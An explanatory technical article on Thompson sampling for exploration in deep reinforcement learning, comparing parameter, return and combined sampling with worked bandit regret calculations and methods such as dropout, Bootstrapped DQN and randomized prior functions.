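# Thompson sampling in deep reinforcement learning: sampling network parameters, returns, or both

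## Exploration, value estimates and Thompson sampling

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favor the actions that earn more. Because the agent gathers its own data, it faces a trade-off between exploitation, taking the action that looks best so far, and exploration, trying other actions in case one is better. Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is a simple way to handle this trade-off. For each available action, the agent draws a random value from a distribution that describes how good the action might be, then takes the action with the highest draw. Researchers now apply the method to agents built on deep neural networks, where they have to decide which distribution to draw from. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland,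 Broekens and Jonker, 2017) separated two candidates, the uncertainty that comes from having little data and the spread of the outcomes themselves, and tested agents that drew from either one or both.

### Returns, action values and the deep Q-network

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment then gives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The return is the sum of all the rewards that follow one state and action, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

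Z(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return Z(s,a) can vary because the environment is random or, even in a deterministic environment, because the policy chooses actions at random. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected value of Z(s,a) over both sources of randomness.

A return consists of its first reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

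Q(s,a) = E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. The same split without the averaging, Z(s,a) = r + γZ(s′,a′), is the distributional Bellman equation, in which the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. The Bellman equation lets an agent learn from single steps, without waiting for an episode (one run from a start state to an end) to finish. The agent takes r + γQ(s′,a′) as its training target and plugs in its current estimate of Q(s′,a′), which may be wrong. This is bootstrapping. The statistical bootstrap, a method of resampling data that appears in later sections, shares only the name.

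In deep reinforcement learning a neural network supplies the estimates. The best-known design is the deep Q-network, or DQN. As Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the squared gap between the prediction Q(s,a;θ) and the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′;θ⁻)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Two devices keep this stable. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and training uses random batches from it rather than only the latest step. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching off the replay badly hurt performance. The target network, with parameters θ⁻, is an older copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only now and then, so that the target does not move with every update. A common variant, double DQN, picks the next action with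 the main network and takes its value from the target network.

A DQN outputs a point estimate of each action's value, but no indication of how many trials that estimate is based on.

### Exploring from point estimates

Epsilon-greedy, the most basic exploration rule, takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. Boltzmann exploration also uses only the estimates, but it makes actions with higher estimates more likely. It picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ brings the choice closer to uniformly random.

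Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, illustrate this drawback with a bandit problem, a reinforcement learning problem with a single state and a reward after every action. Each of three actions gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent has had 600 successes in 1,000 tries of action 1, 400 in 1,000 tries of action 2, and 2 in only five tries of action 3. The estimates for actions 2 and 3 are almost the same, near 0.4. But action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1, while action 3 might well be better.

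An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will stay with action 1 and never find out about action 3. Epsilon-greedy does try the other actions, but it explores action 2 as often as action 3, and it keeps trying a hopeless action however much evidence there is against it. With three actions, this wastes half of the trials that go to actions 2 and 3, and with many actions the waste is larger. Boltzmann exploration does little better here, since nearly equal estimates give nearly equal probabilities. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018) also argue in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* that Boltzmann exploration keeps randomizing among actions with similar values even after the data have shown which one is best.

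Sparse rewards make the problem far worse. Moerland and colleagues illustrate this with the chain task. The environment is a row of N states with two actions in each. One action is correct and moves the agent to the next state; the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward, of 1, comes on reaching the last state. An agent that acts at random must choose correctly N − 1 times in a row, so each episode succeeds with probability p = 2^-(N-1). The average number of failed episodes before the first success is (1 − p)/p, which equals

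2^(N-1) − 1

That is 511 failures for N = 10, 524,287 for N = 20, and about 560 trillion for N = 50. Until the first success, every reward is zero, so the value estimates don't indicate which action is better, and randomly perturbing the greedy choice amounts to guessing.

The task is easy for an agent that keeps track of what it has tried. A wrong action ends the episode at once, so one try is enough to rule it out. If the agent then repeats every correct action it has found and tries something new only at the first undecided state, it fails at most once per state, which for N = 10 means at most 9 failures instead of an average of 511. To do this, the agent needs a record of what remains uncertain, and it needs deep exploration, which means following one plan over many steps to reach something informative.

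In many versions of the chain, the correct action is the same in every state. Moerland and colleagues found that epsilon-greedy solved this ordered version too, which the exponential formula does not predict. They explain that a neural network tends to generalize, so it easily comes to prefer one action everywhere, which is the solution here. A good score on an ordered chain is therefore weak evidence of good exploration. To avoid this problem, they drew the correct action at random for each state.

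Chain-like tasks are still a standard test. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, used DeepSea, a relative of the chain, at sizes up to N = 50, where there are about 10^15 possible trajectories. An agent using Thompson sampling with a single network solved it, and the experience it needed grew only as about N^1.45.

### Thompson's rule

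Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the rule he had published two years before. Let P be the probability, given the results so far, that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2. The usual practice was to treat the two alike up to a certain point and then drop one entirely. Thompson proposed giving treatment 1 to a share P of the patients instead. The risk of assigning treatment 1 when it is worse is then P(1 − P), which equals the risk of the opposite mistake, (1 − P)P. No other apportionment makes the two risks equal.

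Computing P by hand was laborious, so Thompson built a machine from the lid of a cardboard box and some bearing balls. He dulled some of the balls with copper sulphate so that each treatment had its own kind. A treatment with r failures and s successes got r + s + 1 balls. He shuffled all the balls, let them line up, and read from the left. The next patient got treatment 1 if its (r₁ + 1)th ball came before treatment 2's (r₂ + 1)th, where r₁ and r₂ are the two treatments' numbers of failures. In four simulated trials of 40 patients each, with treatment 1 always failing and treatment 2 failing half the time, the machine assigned treatment 1 to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients.

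Shuffling the balls in the box amounts to giving each one a random position between 0 and 1. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the position of ball number r + 1 has exactly the distribution of the treatment's unknown failure rate given the data. The box therefore draws one plausible failure rate for each treatment and picks the treatment with the lower rate, as modern Thompson sampling does.

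The distribution of an unknown quantity after taking the data into account is its posterior. In today's form, Thompson sampling draws one value for each action from the posterior of that action's value and takes the action with the highest draw. If Θₐ stands for the uncertain value of action a, the probability of choosing a is

π(a) = P(Θₐ is larger than the value of every other action)

which is just the probability that a is the best action, given what the agent has seen. Nobody has to calculate that probability, since drawing and comparing is enough. In the three-action bandit, Thompson sampling picks the actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The hopeless action gets nothing and the barely tried one gets a fair share.

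A second example, from Moerland and colleagues, isolates the effect of uncertainty. An agent has two actions, and its posteriors for their values are both Gaussian. Action 1 has mean 0 and action 2 has mean 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two draws is again Gaussian, with mean 0 − 2 = −2 and standard deviation √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, and it is positive with probability 0.08. So the agent takes the action that looks worse 8% of the time. Now raise the standard deviation of action 1 to 5 and leave everything else alone. The difference still has mean −2, but its standard deviation is √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1, and the probability rises to 0.35. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration behave identically in the two cases, because the means have not changed; at temperature 1 the Boltzmann probability of action 1 is 0.12 both times. (The paper's appendix prints a mean of −1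 and a standard deviation of √2 for the difference in both cases, which would give 0.24, but the probabilities of 0.08 and 0.35 are right.)

Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean, here a success probability. Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading this value as a plausible outcome of the next trial. The next outcome follows the posterior predictive distribution, which includes both the noise in the outcome and the uncertainty about the mean. After a thousand trials of action 2, the posterior of its mean is tightly concentrated near 0.4, but the next outcome will still be 0 or 1, however much data is collected.

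Thompson sampling is only as good as its posterior. *Priors Matter* (2025) points out that an agent explores too much if its posterior narrows too slowly and too little if it narrows too fast. This is a serious problem for neural networks because the exact posterior over their weights is intractable, so every practical method approximates it.

### Which uncertainty to draw from

Parameter uncertainty, also called parametric or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the action value that comes from limited data. The true Q(s,a) for a given policy is a fixed number, but the agent has to estimate it from a finite sample. This uncertainty should shrink as the agent collects more data.

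Return uncertainty is the spread of the return itself. For example, suppose an agent in a three-state chain with no discounting has already made the correct choice in state 1. If its policy in state 2 is a coin toss, the return is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. Even if the agent estimated that average perfectly, with no parameter uncertainty left, the return would still vary. This spread comes entirely from the agent's own coin toss, so it disappears once the policy always picks the correct action and the return is always 1.

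Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. If the last state of the chain gave a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, the return would vary even under a policy that always picks the correct action. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore only one source of return uncertainty. Surveys of exploration tend to distinguish only epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Hao and colleagues, for example, attribute the first to insufficient learning and the second to intrinsic randomness. Neither category obviously covers the spread in returns that the agent's own policy creates.

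Moerland and colleagues confine their argument to deterministic environments, where the policy is the only source of variation in returns. Two actions may have the same mean return, but one always gives the same return while the other's returns are sometimes excellent and sometimes poor. The agent has reason to favour the second action, because it can change its policy to get the excellent returns more often. This reasoning fails for a lottery ticket, because no policy can make the ticket more likely to win.

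Their last term, Bellman uncertainty, covers uncertainty of either kind that the agent passes back from later states through the Bellman equation. Ordinary bootstrapping treats the estimate Q(s′,a′) in the training target as if it were known. An agent that has visited the first state of a long chain many times may therefore become confident about the value of an action there while knowing almost nothing about later states. This cannot happen in a bandit, which has no later states.

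These distinctions lead to three versions of Thompson sampling for a network that can represent uncertainty. In the general form, the agent draws a set of network parameters, uses the network with those parameters to draw one return for each action, and takes the action with the highest return. The other two versions each leave out one of these draws.

| Variant | What the agent draws | What stays fixed | What the draw is meant to express |
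|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sampling | One set of network parameters | The return distribution plays no part; each action counts at its mean value under those parameters | Doubt about the action values because of limited data |
| Return sampling | One return per action | The network parameters, at their current estimates | The spread of returns, including good outcomes that a better policy could make regular |
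| Combined sampling | One set of parameters, then one return per action | Nothing | Both at once |

Moerland and colleagues use the term parametric exploration for sampling network parameters, return exploration for sampling returns, and uncertain return exploration for sampling both. Their Double Uncertain Value Network (DUVN) supports the combined version.

The variants also differ in how well they suit deep exploration. One set of parameters assigns a value to every action in every state, so an agent can keep a single draw for an episode and follow its plan. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar redraw at intervals on the order of an episode's length, in keeping with their theory for episodic learning and because more frequent redrawing makes the training gradients noisier. Moerland and colleagues did not hold their draws fixed, though they note that an agent could keep the same parameters for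 a whole episode. A draw of returns applies only to the actions in the current state, so the agent has to draw again at the next one.

More data should narrow parameter uncertainty in any environment, but return uncertainty vanishes only if the environment is deterministic and the policy converges. Moerland and colleagues hope that under combined sampling the whole distribution will then shrink to a single point at the optimal value. In a random environment the returns remain spread out, and they advise acting on the expected return.

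## Sampling the mean, the payoff or both in a one-step problem

A bandit has no later states, so the return is the reward, or payoff, from one round. If the payoffs are Gaussian, a short calculation gives the exact probability that each version of Thompson sampling picks the wrong action.

### Three draws from the same data

Suppose an agent has tried an action n times and the payoffs averaged m. Each payoff is the action's true mean plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation s. The average of n payoffs then has a standard deviation of s/√n around the true mean. If the agent starts with a flat prior, meaning that it treats every value of the mean as equally plausible beforehand, its posterior for the mean is a Gaussian with mean m and variance s²/n, written N(m, s²/n). The three versions use these numbers differently:

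- Parameter sampling draws a plausible mean from N(m, s²/n).
- Return sampling takes m to be the true mean and draws a payoff from N(m, s²).
- Combined sampling draws a plausible mean and then a payoff around it. The two variances add, so the result follows N(m, s² + s²/n), which is the posterior predictive distribution.

Suppose two actions have true means of 1.0 and 0.5 and noise of s = 1. The agent has tried each one 100 times, and its estimates happen to equal the true means. It picks the worse action whenever that action's draw is higher. The worse action's draw minus the better action's draw is Gaussian, with mean −0.5 and variance equal to the sum of the two draws' variances.

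Under parameter sampling, the difference between the two actions' draws has a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The gap between the actions' means is then 3.5 standard deviations, so the worse action's draw is higher with probability 0.0002. Under return sampling, the variance is 1 + 1 = 2, the gap is 0.35 standard deviations, and the probability is 0.3618. Combined sampling has a variance of 2.02 and a probability of 0.3625.

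The same calculation for other amounts of data gives these probabilities of picking the worse action:

| Tries of each action | Parameter sampling | Return sampling | Combined sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3618 | 0.3618 | 0.4013 |
| 10 | 0.1318 | 0.3618 | 0.3680 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.3618 | 0.3625 |
| 1,000 | below 10^-28 | 0.3618 | 0.3619 |

After one try, parameter sampling and return sampling are identical, because the posterior variance, s²/1, equals the payoff variance, s². As the number of tries grows, the posterior narrows while the payoff distribution keeps the same width. Combined sampling includes the uncertainty about the means, but after 100 tries this makes up only about 1% of the variance of each draw, so the agent behaves almost exactly as if it were sampling returns alone.

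In practice, each estimate would differ from the true mean, typically by about 0.1 after 100 tries. Averaging over these errors raises the probability for parameter sampling to 0.006 and leaves the other two at about 0.36, so the result does not depend on assuming that the estimates equal the true means.

### Linear and logarithmic regret

Regret is the total reward lost over time compared with always taking the best action. Each choice of the worse action adds 0.5 to the regret, so return sampling loses 0.3618 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18 per round, or about 1,800 over 10,000 rounds and 18,000 over 100,000. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear regret, and it means that the agent never settles on the best action. An agent that tossed a coin every round would lose 0.25 per round, so return sampling avoids only a little more than a quarter of that loss.

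Ordinary Thompson sampling, which draws from the posterior of the mean, does far better. Once the agent knows the better action's mean well and has tried the worse action k times, the chance that the worse action's draw comes out on top falls roughly as exp(−kΔ²/2s²), where Δ is the gap between the true means. Over T rounds the agent keeps returning to the worse action until that chance is down to around 1/T. This happens at about

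k = (2s²/Δ²) ln T

tries. Each try costs Δ, so the regret is about (2s²/Δ) ln T. In the example this is 4 ln T, or about 37 after 10,000 rounds, from some 74 tries of the worse action. Running ten times as long adds only about 9.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved this constant correct in *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits*. For two actions with Gaussian payoffs and known noise, they showed that drawing from N(m, s²/n) gives a regret that, divided by ln T, converges to 2s²/Δ. This matches a lower bound that Lai and Robbins established in 1985. Agrawal and Goyal published the first finite-time analysis of Thompson sampling's regret only in 2012. The constant describes long runs, so 37 is only a rough guide for 10,000 rounds.

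Return sampling might be just Thompson sampling with a posterior that is too wide, and the harm might be modest. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much harm a wrong width does in a two-action Gaussian bandit. The agent draws from N(m, θ/n), so θ = s² gives the correct posterior.

If θ is at least s², the regret divided by ln T tends to 2θ/Δ. A posterior twice as wide as it should be (θ = 4s²) quadruples the long-run regret in the example to 16 ln T, or about 147 after 10,000 rounds, but the growth remains logarithmic. If θ is smaller than s², the regret grows roughly as T^(1−θ/s²), which is the square root of T for θ = s²/2. Too little exploration is worse because a few unlucky early payoffs can make the better action look bad, and an agent whose posterior is too narrow may take a very long time to try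 it again. In simulations by Guo and colleagues with a gap of 1, noise of 3 and 5,000 rounds, regret also rose much more steeply as θ fell below its best value than as it rose above it.

Return sampling falls outside this range. Drawing from N(m, s²) amounts to setting θ = ns², which grows with every try and eventually exceeds any constant factor. The agent keeps acting as though it had tried each action only once.

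The logarithmic guarantee assumes that the agent knows the noise variance. If the agent has to estimate it as well, the lower bound in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) rises to Δ/(½ ln(1 + Δ²/s²)) times ln T. In the example, that is about 4.5 ln T instead of 4 ln T. Whether Thompson sampling reaches this bound depends on the prior.

The guarantee is also less secure when actions share parameters. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector whose mean payoff is its inner product with an unknown parameter vector, so trying one action tells the agent something about others. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, constructed cases in which the agent assumes the wrong noise or the wrong prior and the early rounds leave its estimate biased. The agent must then choose between the zero vector, whose mean payoff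 is always 0, and a better action that it estimates to be much worse. It picks the zero vector, learns nothing from the payoff, and faces the same choice again with the same estimate. This can continue for a number of rounds exponential in the number of parameters, even when the real payoffs are less noisy than the agent assumes. Regret grows linearly during that time because the draws vary too little in the direction that matters, which is the opposite of the problem with return sampling.

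### Unequal noise and no noise

An agent that samples returns explores more when payoffs are noisier, even if it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the better action has noise of 0.1 and the worse action has noise of 3, with the same means as before. The difference between two sampled payoffs has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 3²) ≈ 3.0, so the agent picks the worse action 43% of the time. It loses 0.22 per round, close to what it would lose by choosing at random.

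Noise also affects parameter sampling, but with good reason, because a noisy action's mean takes more tries to estimate. After 100 tries of each action, parameter sampling picks the noisy worse action 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.02% when both actions have noise of 1. After 1,000 tries of each, the probability of this mistake is below one in ten million.

With only two Gaussian actions, it doesn't matter which one is noisy, because the probability that return sampling picks each action depends on the noise only through the sum of the variances. With three actions, return sampling can favor the noisier of two equally bad ones. Suppose the best action has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other two have mean 0.5, one with standard deviation 0.1 and the other with 3. Even after the agent has learned the means, return sampling picks the noisy inferior action about 43% of the time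 and the quiet one less than once in 5,000 rounds, although an agent that wants a high average payoff has no reason to treat the two differently.

If every action instead has noise of 0.1, return sampling picks the worse of the two original actions with probability 0.0002 and looks like a sensible method. Parameter sampling has the same probability of picking the worse action after 100 tries with noise of 1, but for return sampling the probability does not depend on the number of tries. Low regret for return sampling in such a problem is due more to the low noise than to the method.

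When payoffs are fixed, a network that has learned them puts its whole distribution for each action on a single value. Every draw then equals the mean, so the agent takes the best action it knows and return sampling stops exploring, as it should. Any exploration before that point must come from the initial width of the network's distributions. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, rely on this by starting with broad distributions that narrow during learning.

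The time the agent takes to find the better action depends heavily on the starting width w. Suppose the fixed payoffs are 1.0 and 0.5, and the agent has learned the payoff of the worse action but never tried the better one. The network's distribution for the untried action is still N(0, w²), and in each round the agent tries that action if the draw exceeds 0.5. With w = 1 this happens with probability 0.31, so the agent finds the better action after about three rounds on average. With w = 0.1 the probability is about 3 in 10 million, and the average rises to about 3.5 million rounds.

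In this special case, the starting width acts as a prior. A single try reveals a fixed payoff, so an agent using ordinary Thompson sampling with the prior N(0, w²) would behave identically, provided that the network learns each payoff immediately and does not change the other action's distribution. The two methods behave differently once the payoffs vary.

### One imagined payoff or many

Combined sampling draws a possible next payoff for each action, accounting for both uncertainty about the mean and randomness in the payoff, and picks the action with the highest draw. This is appealing in practice because many machine learning models already predict the next outcome. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) cites several recent proposals for doing this with a sequence model (a model that predicts the next item from the ones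 before it), and shows that the method can have linear regret.

A prediction of the next outcome combines what the agent does not know with randomness that nobody could predict. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives an example of two agents with different beliefs about a coin. The first believes that each toss comes up heads with probability 2/3, independently of the others. The second believes that the coin always lands the same way, with a probability of 2/3 that it is always heads and 1/3 that it is always tails. Both agents give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, but the first gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/27 and the second gives it 1/3. They also disagree about the value of tossing the coin once, which would show the second agent how every later toss will land but teach the first nothing.

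*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a bandit problem in which this loses reward. All but one of the A actions are fair coins that pay 1 or 0, and the agent knows this. The remaining action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. The sensible plan is to try that action once and stay with it if it pays 1.

With exact Thompson sampling, the agent draws 0.5, the known mean, for each fair coin and either 0 or 1 for the unknown action. It therefore tries the unknown action with probability one half in each round and learns its payoff after two rounds on average. The expected regret is 0.5, however many actions there are. If the agent instead uses only predictions of the next payoff, all A actions look the same, since each pays 1 with probability one half. It can find the informative action only by luck, and its regret grows in proportion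 to A. Sampling a payoff for each action is worse still. Even after the agent learns that the unknown action always pays 1, each fair coin's sampled payoff is also 1 half the time, so the agent keeps choosing fair coins forever.

Cai and colleagues keep the sequence model but use it to generate many payoffs for each action instead of one. The model adds each generated payoff to the history as if it were real and generates the next from the longer history. The agent then compares the actions by the average of their generated payoffs. If the model is correct, the average over all the missing payoffs is a valid posterior draw.

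In the Gaussian bandit, increasing M moves the agent gradually from combined sampling to parameter sampling. The average of M payoffs generated in this way has variance s²/n + s²/M, because the payoffs in a sequence share one plausible mean and only the noise around that mean averages out. With M = 1 this is combined sampling. With M = 500 and 100 tries of each action, the variance is 0.012 and the agent picks the worse action with probability 0.0006, compared with 0.3625 for M = 1. As M grows further, the probability approaches the 0.0002 of parameter sampling.

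The model has to feed each imagined payoff back into the history. If it instead made 500 separate predictions of the next payoff, the uncertainty about the mean would average out along with the noise. The variance of the average prediction would be about 0.002, and the agent would stop exploring no matter how little data it had.

In a test with 10 actions and payoffs of 0 or 1, Cai and colleagues used a trained network to generate 500 payoffs per action. The regret was close to that of Thompson sampling with the true model, although the network never explicitly represented an unknown parameter. An agent can therefore sample a plausible mean without drawing parameters, as long as it averages out the payoff noise before comparing actions.

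### The coin example and the reply to it

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue against exploring with distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole distribution of returns, as a substitute for a posterior. They give the example of a coin that has come up heads n times and tails n times. As n grows, the posterior for the probability of heads concentrates around 0.5, while the learned distribution of outcomes concentrates on 0 and 1, the only values a toss can give.

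With a flat prior, the posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.22 after one head and one tail, 0.05 after 50 of each, and 0.016 after 500 of each. The standard deviation of the outcome stays at 0.5. An agent that mistook the outcome distribution for its own uncertainty would therefore see no reduction in uncertainty after 1,000 tosses.

The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* turns the mistake into a bound on regret. An agent with full information chooses between a fair coin that pays 1 or 0 and an action that always pays 1 − ε, with ε between 0 and ½. Thompson sampling picks the fixed payoff every time and has no regret. If the agent samples outcomes instead, the coin's draw is 1 in half of the rounds, which beats 1 − ε, and every choice of the coin costs ½ − ε on average. The regret over T rounds is therefore at least

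½(½ − ε)T

For ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. The agent already knows everything about the problem, so it learns nothing by incurring this loss.

Osband and colleagues conclude that only the uncertainty in an agent's beliefs matters for exploration, not the noise in the outcomes. They add that confusing the two can also harm an agent that cares about risk, because it needs the spread of outcomes and a posterior for the mean is a poor substitute. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) take the same position in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. They call the two rules sampling-epistemic and sampling-aleatoric, identify only sampling-epistemic with Thompson sampling, and expect it to learn from less data.

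The argument is decisive for bandits, because the agent makes no later choices that could change an action's payoffs. It does not settle the question for deterministic tasks with several steps. Moerland and colleagues reply that the spread in returns there comes from the agent's own policy. They left open how to separate that spread from the environment's noise when both are present.

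## Drawing a network from a distribution over its parameters

In a Gaussian bandit, an agent can draw a plausible mean from N(m, s²/n) because the posterior has a formula. The posterior over a neural network's weights has no usable formula, so deep-RL agents draw samples indirectly by making part of the training or the forward pass random. The spread of these samples helps exploration only if it narrows where the agent has a lot of data and stays wide where it has none.

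### Dropout left on at decision time

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. All units are normally on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. They showed that dropout training approximately fits a distribution over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions. Each forward pass with a new random subset of units switched off is then one approximate draw from that posterior.

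Gal and Ghahramani tested this on a simulated agent that moves around a two-dimensional world, with rewards for reaching red circles and penalties for green ones. Before each action, the agent ran one pass with dropout on and took the action with the highest output. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 training batches of the start-up phase, while an epsilon-greedy agent needed 175. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. The researchers attributed this to its random moves, which continued after the epsilon-greedy agent had switched to pure exploitation.

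A lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains why the random moves do not fade. Dropout training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

E[L(x, y; θ, W)] + R(θ)

where L is the loss on a data point (x, y), W is the random pattern of switched-off units, R is a regularization penalty, and the average runs over the data points and the patterns. Now duplicate the whole data set. The average over the doubled set equals the average over the original for every θ, so the minimizing θ is the same. The dropout rate is a fixed setting, so the patterns have the same distribution too. The network's random outputs are therefore spread exactly as before, whether the agent has seen the data once or a thousand times. A true posterior would narrow by a factor of about √2 with each doubling.

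Suppose the estimate of an action's value is the sum of ten weights, dropout removes each weight with probability 0.1, and the observed payoffs average m. Minimizing the average squared error gives draws with a mean of 0.99m and a standard deviation of 0.10m, however many payoffs there are. The spread therefore depends on the size of the estimate instead of the amount of evidence. An action worth 1 still has a standard deviation of 0.10 after a million tries. An action that paid 0 on its only try has a standard deviation of 0, so the agent treats its value as certain.

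Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer call their lemma somewhat contrived, since real data rarely repeat exactly. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the penalty R also shrinks as the data set grows, so the fitted weights can shift a little, but the dropout rate still does not depend on the data. A later variant learns the rate from the data, but has no guarantee on how quickly its approximation improves. Dropout has also performed poorly in deep RL. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's dropout agent did no better on Atari games than a policy that picked actions uniformly at random.

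### An ensemble trained on resampled data

The statistical bootstrap measures how much an estimate depends on the particular data collected. It builds many artificial data sets by sampling from the real one with replacement and recomputes the estimate on each. When the estimate is the average of n payoffs with noise s, the recomputed averages have a standard deviation of about s/√n, which matches the bandit posterior under a flat prior. Picking one of these averages at random is therefore close to a Thompson draw.

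Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, applied this to a deep Q-network:

1. The network has K output branches, called heads, on top of shared layers. Each head gives its own estimate of every action value.
2. For each head, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether that head will train on the new data, and stores the results in the replay buffer. With a fair coin, each head trains on a random half of the data, and averages over random halves also scatter around the overall average by about s/√n.
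3. Each head trains against its own target network, so its estimate in one state stays consistent with its own estimates in later states.
4. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and acts greedily on that head until the episode ends.

On Atari, scores were similar whatever share of the data the coin tosses gave each head, so Osband and colleagues trained all ten heads on all the data, which saved computation. The heads then differed only because they started from different random weights and trained toward different targets. This makes them an ensemble but not a bootstrap, and no formula connects their spread to a posterior.

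Bootstrapped DQN still worked as an exploration method. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human performance about 30% faster than DQN on average, with less than 20% more running time. Its peak performance was roughly similar to DQN's. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but failed to learn properly from that success. DQN had not received any reward after 200 million frames.

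### One draw per step or one per episode

Osband and colleagues also tested an agent that picked a new head at every time step, as a literal reading of Thompson's rule for bandits would suggest. The test environments were chains with a small reward at the near end and a much larger one at the far end. Only the agent that kept one head for the whole episode coped with long chains. An agent with the same architecture that picked a new head at each step failed, and so did one that followed the majority vote of the heads.

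In the chain task with 10 states, for example, the agent must choose correctly nine times in a row. Suppose one of ten heads gives the far end a high value and therefore favors the correct action everywhere, while the other nine favor the wrong action. An agent that keeps one head per episode picks the optimistic head in one episode out of ten, so it needs about ten episodes on average to reach the end. An agent that picks a new head at every step must pick the optimistic one nine times in a row, which happens about once in a billion episodes. Under majority vote the agent never reaches the end, because the nine other heads always outvote the optimistic one.

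Drawing a new network at each step makes the agent's choices in different states independent, so its chance of completing a long plan shrinks exponentially with the plan's length, as it does for epsilon-greedy. An agent that keeps one network for the whole episode follows a single plan. In a bandit the two methods are the same, because an episode lasts one step. Gal and Ghahramani's agent drew a new dropout pattern for every action, so it would have struggled with deep exploration even if the spread of its draws had been the right size.

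Keeping the sampled network also works in a noisy environment. In a second chain, the move toward the goal succeeded only half the time and otherwise sent the agent backwards. There, Bootstrapped DQN had about as little regret over 2,000 episodes as an exact form of posterior sampling that used the true table of states.

### Zero rewards and fixed random functions

Resampling can only reproduce what is in the data, so if every reward so far has been zero, every resampled data set contains only zero rewards. A head that outputs zero for all states and actions fits such data perfectly, because its training target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is also zero. All the heads can therefore settle on zero, even in states the agent has never visited, which leaves it no reason to visit them. By contrast, a Bayesian agent with a flat prior on the chance of success still has a posterior mean of 1/7 after five failures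 and no successes.

Bootstrapped DQN partly avoids this because the random starting weights leave some disagreement between heads, but nothing maintains that disagreement as training continues. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a permanent source of disagreement. Each member k of the ensemble gets an extra network with random weights that never change, and its action value is

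Qₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + β pₖ(s,a)

where fₖ is the trainable network, pₖ is the fixed random one, and β sets its influence. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the targets. In states with data, fₖ learns to cancel pₖ, and the members agree. In states without data, nothing forces fₖ to cancel pₖ, so the members disagree and some of them predict a positive value worth investigating.

When the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, this recipe gives exact posterior draws. The case of a single unknown value θ shows why. Let the prior be N(0, λ) and let the agent have n payoffs yᵢ with noise variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives θ a posterior variance of 1/A, where

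A = n/σ² + 1/λ

To produce a draw by training, sample θ̃ from the prior, add fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every payoff to get ỹᵢ, and find the θ that minimizes

Σ(ỹᵢ − θ)² + (σ²/λ)(θ − θ̃)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (Σỹᵢ/σ² + θ̃/λ)/A

The added noise and θ̃ both have mean zero, so the mean of this solution is Σyᵢ/(σ²A), which is the posterior mean. The term Σỹᵢ/σ² has variance n/σ², and the term θ̃/λ has variance 1/λ. These sum to A, and dividing by A² gives 1/A, the posterior variance. The solution is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so it is also Gaussian, and its distribution is therefore the posterior.

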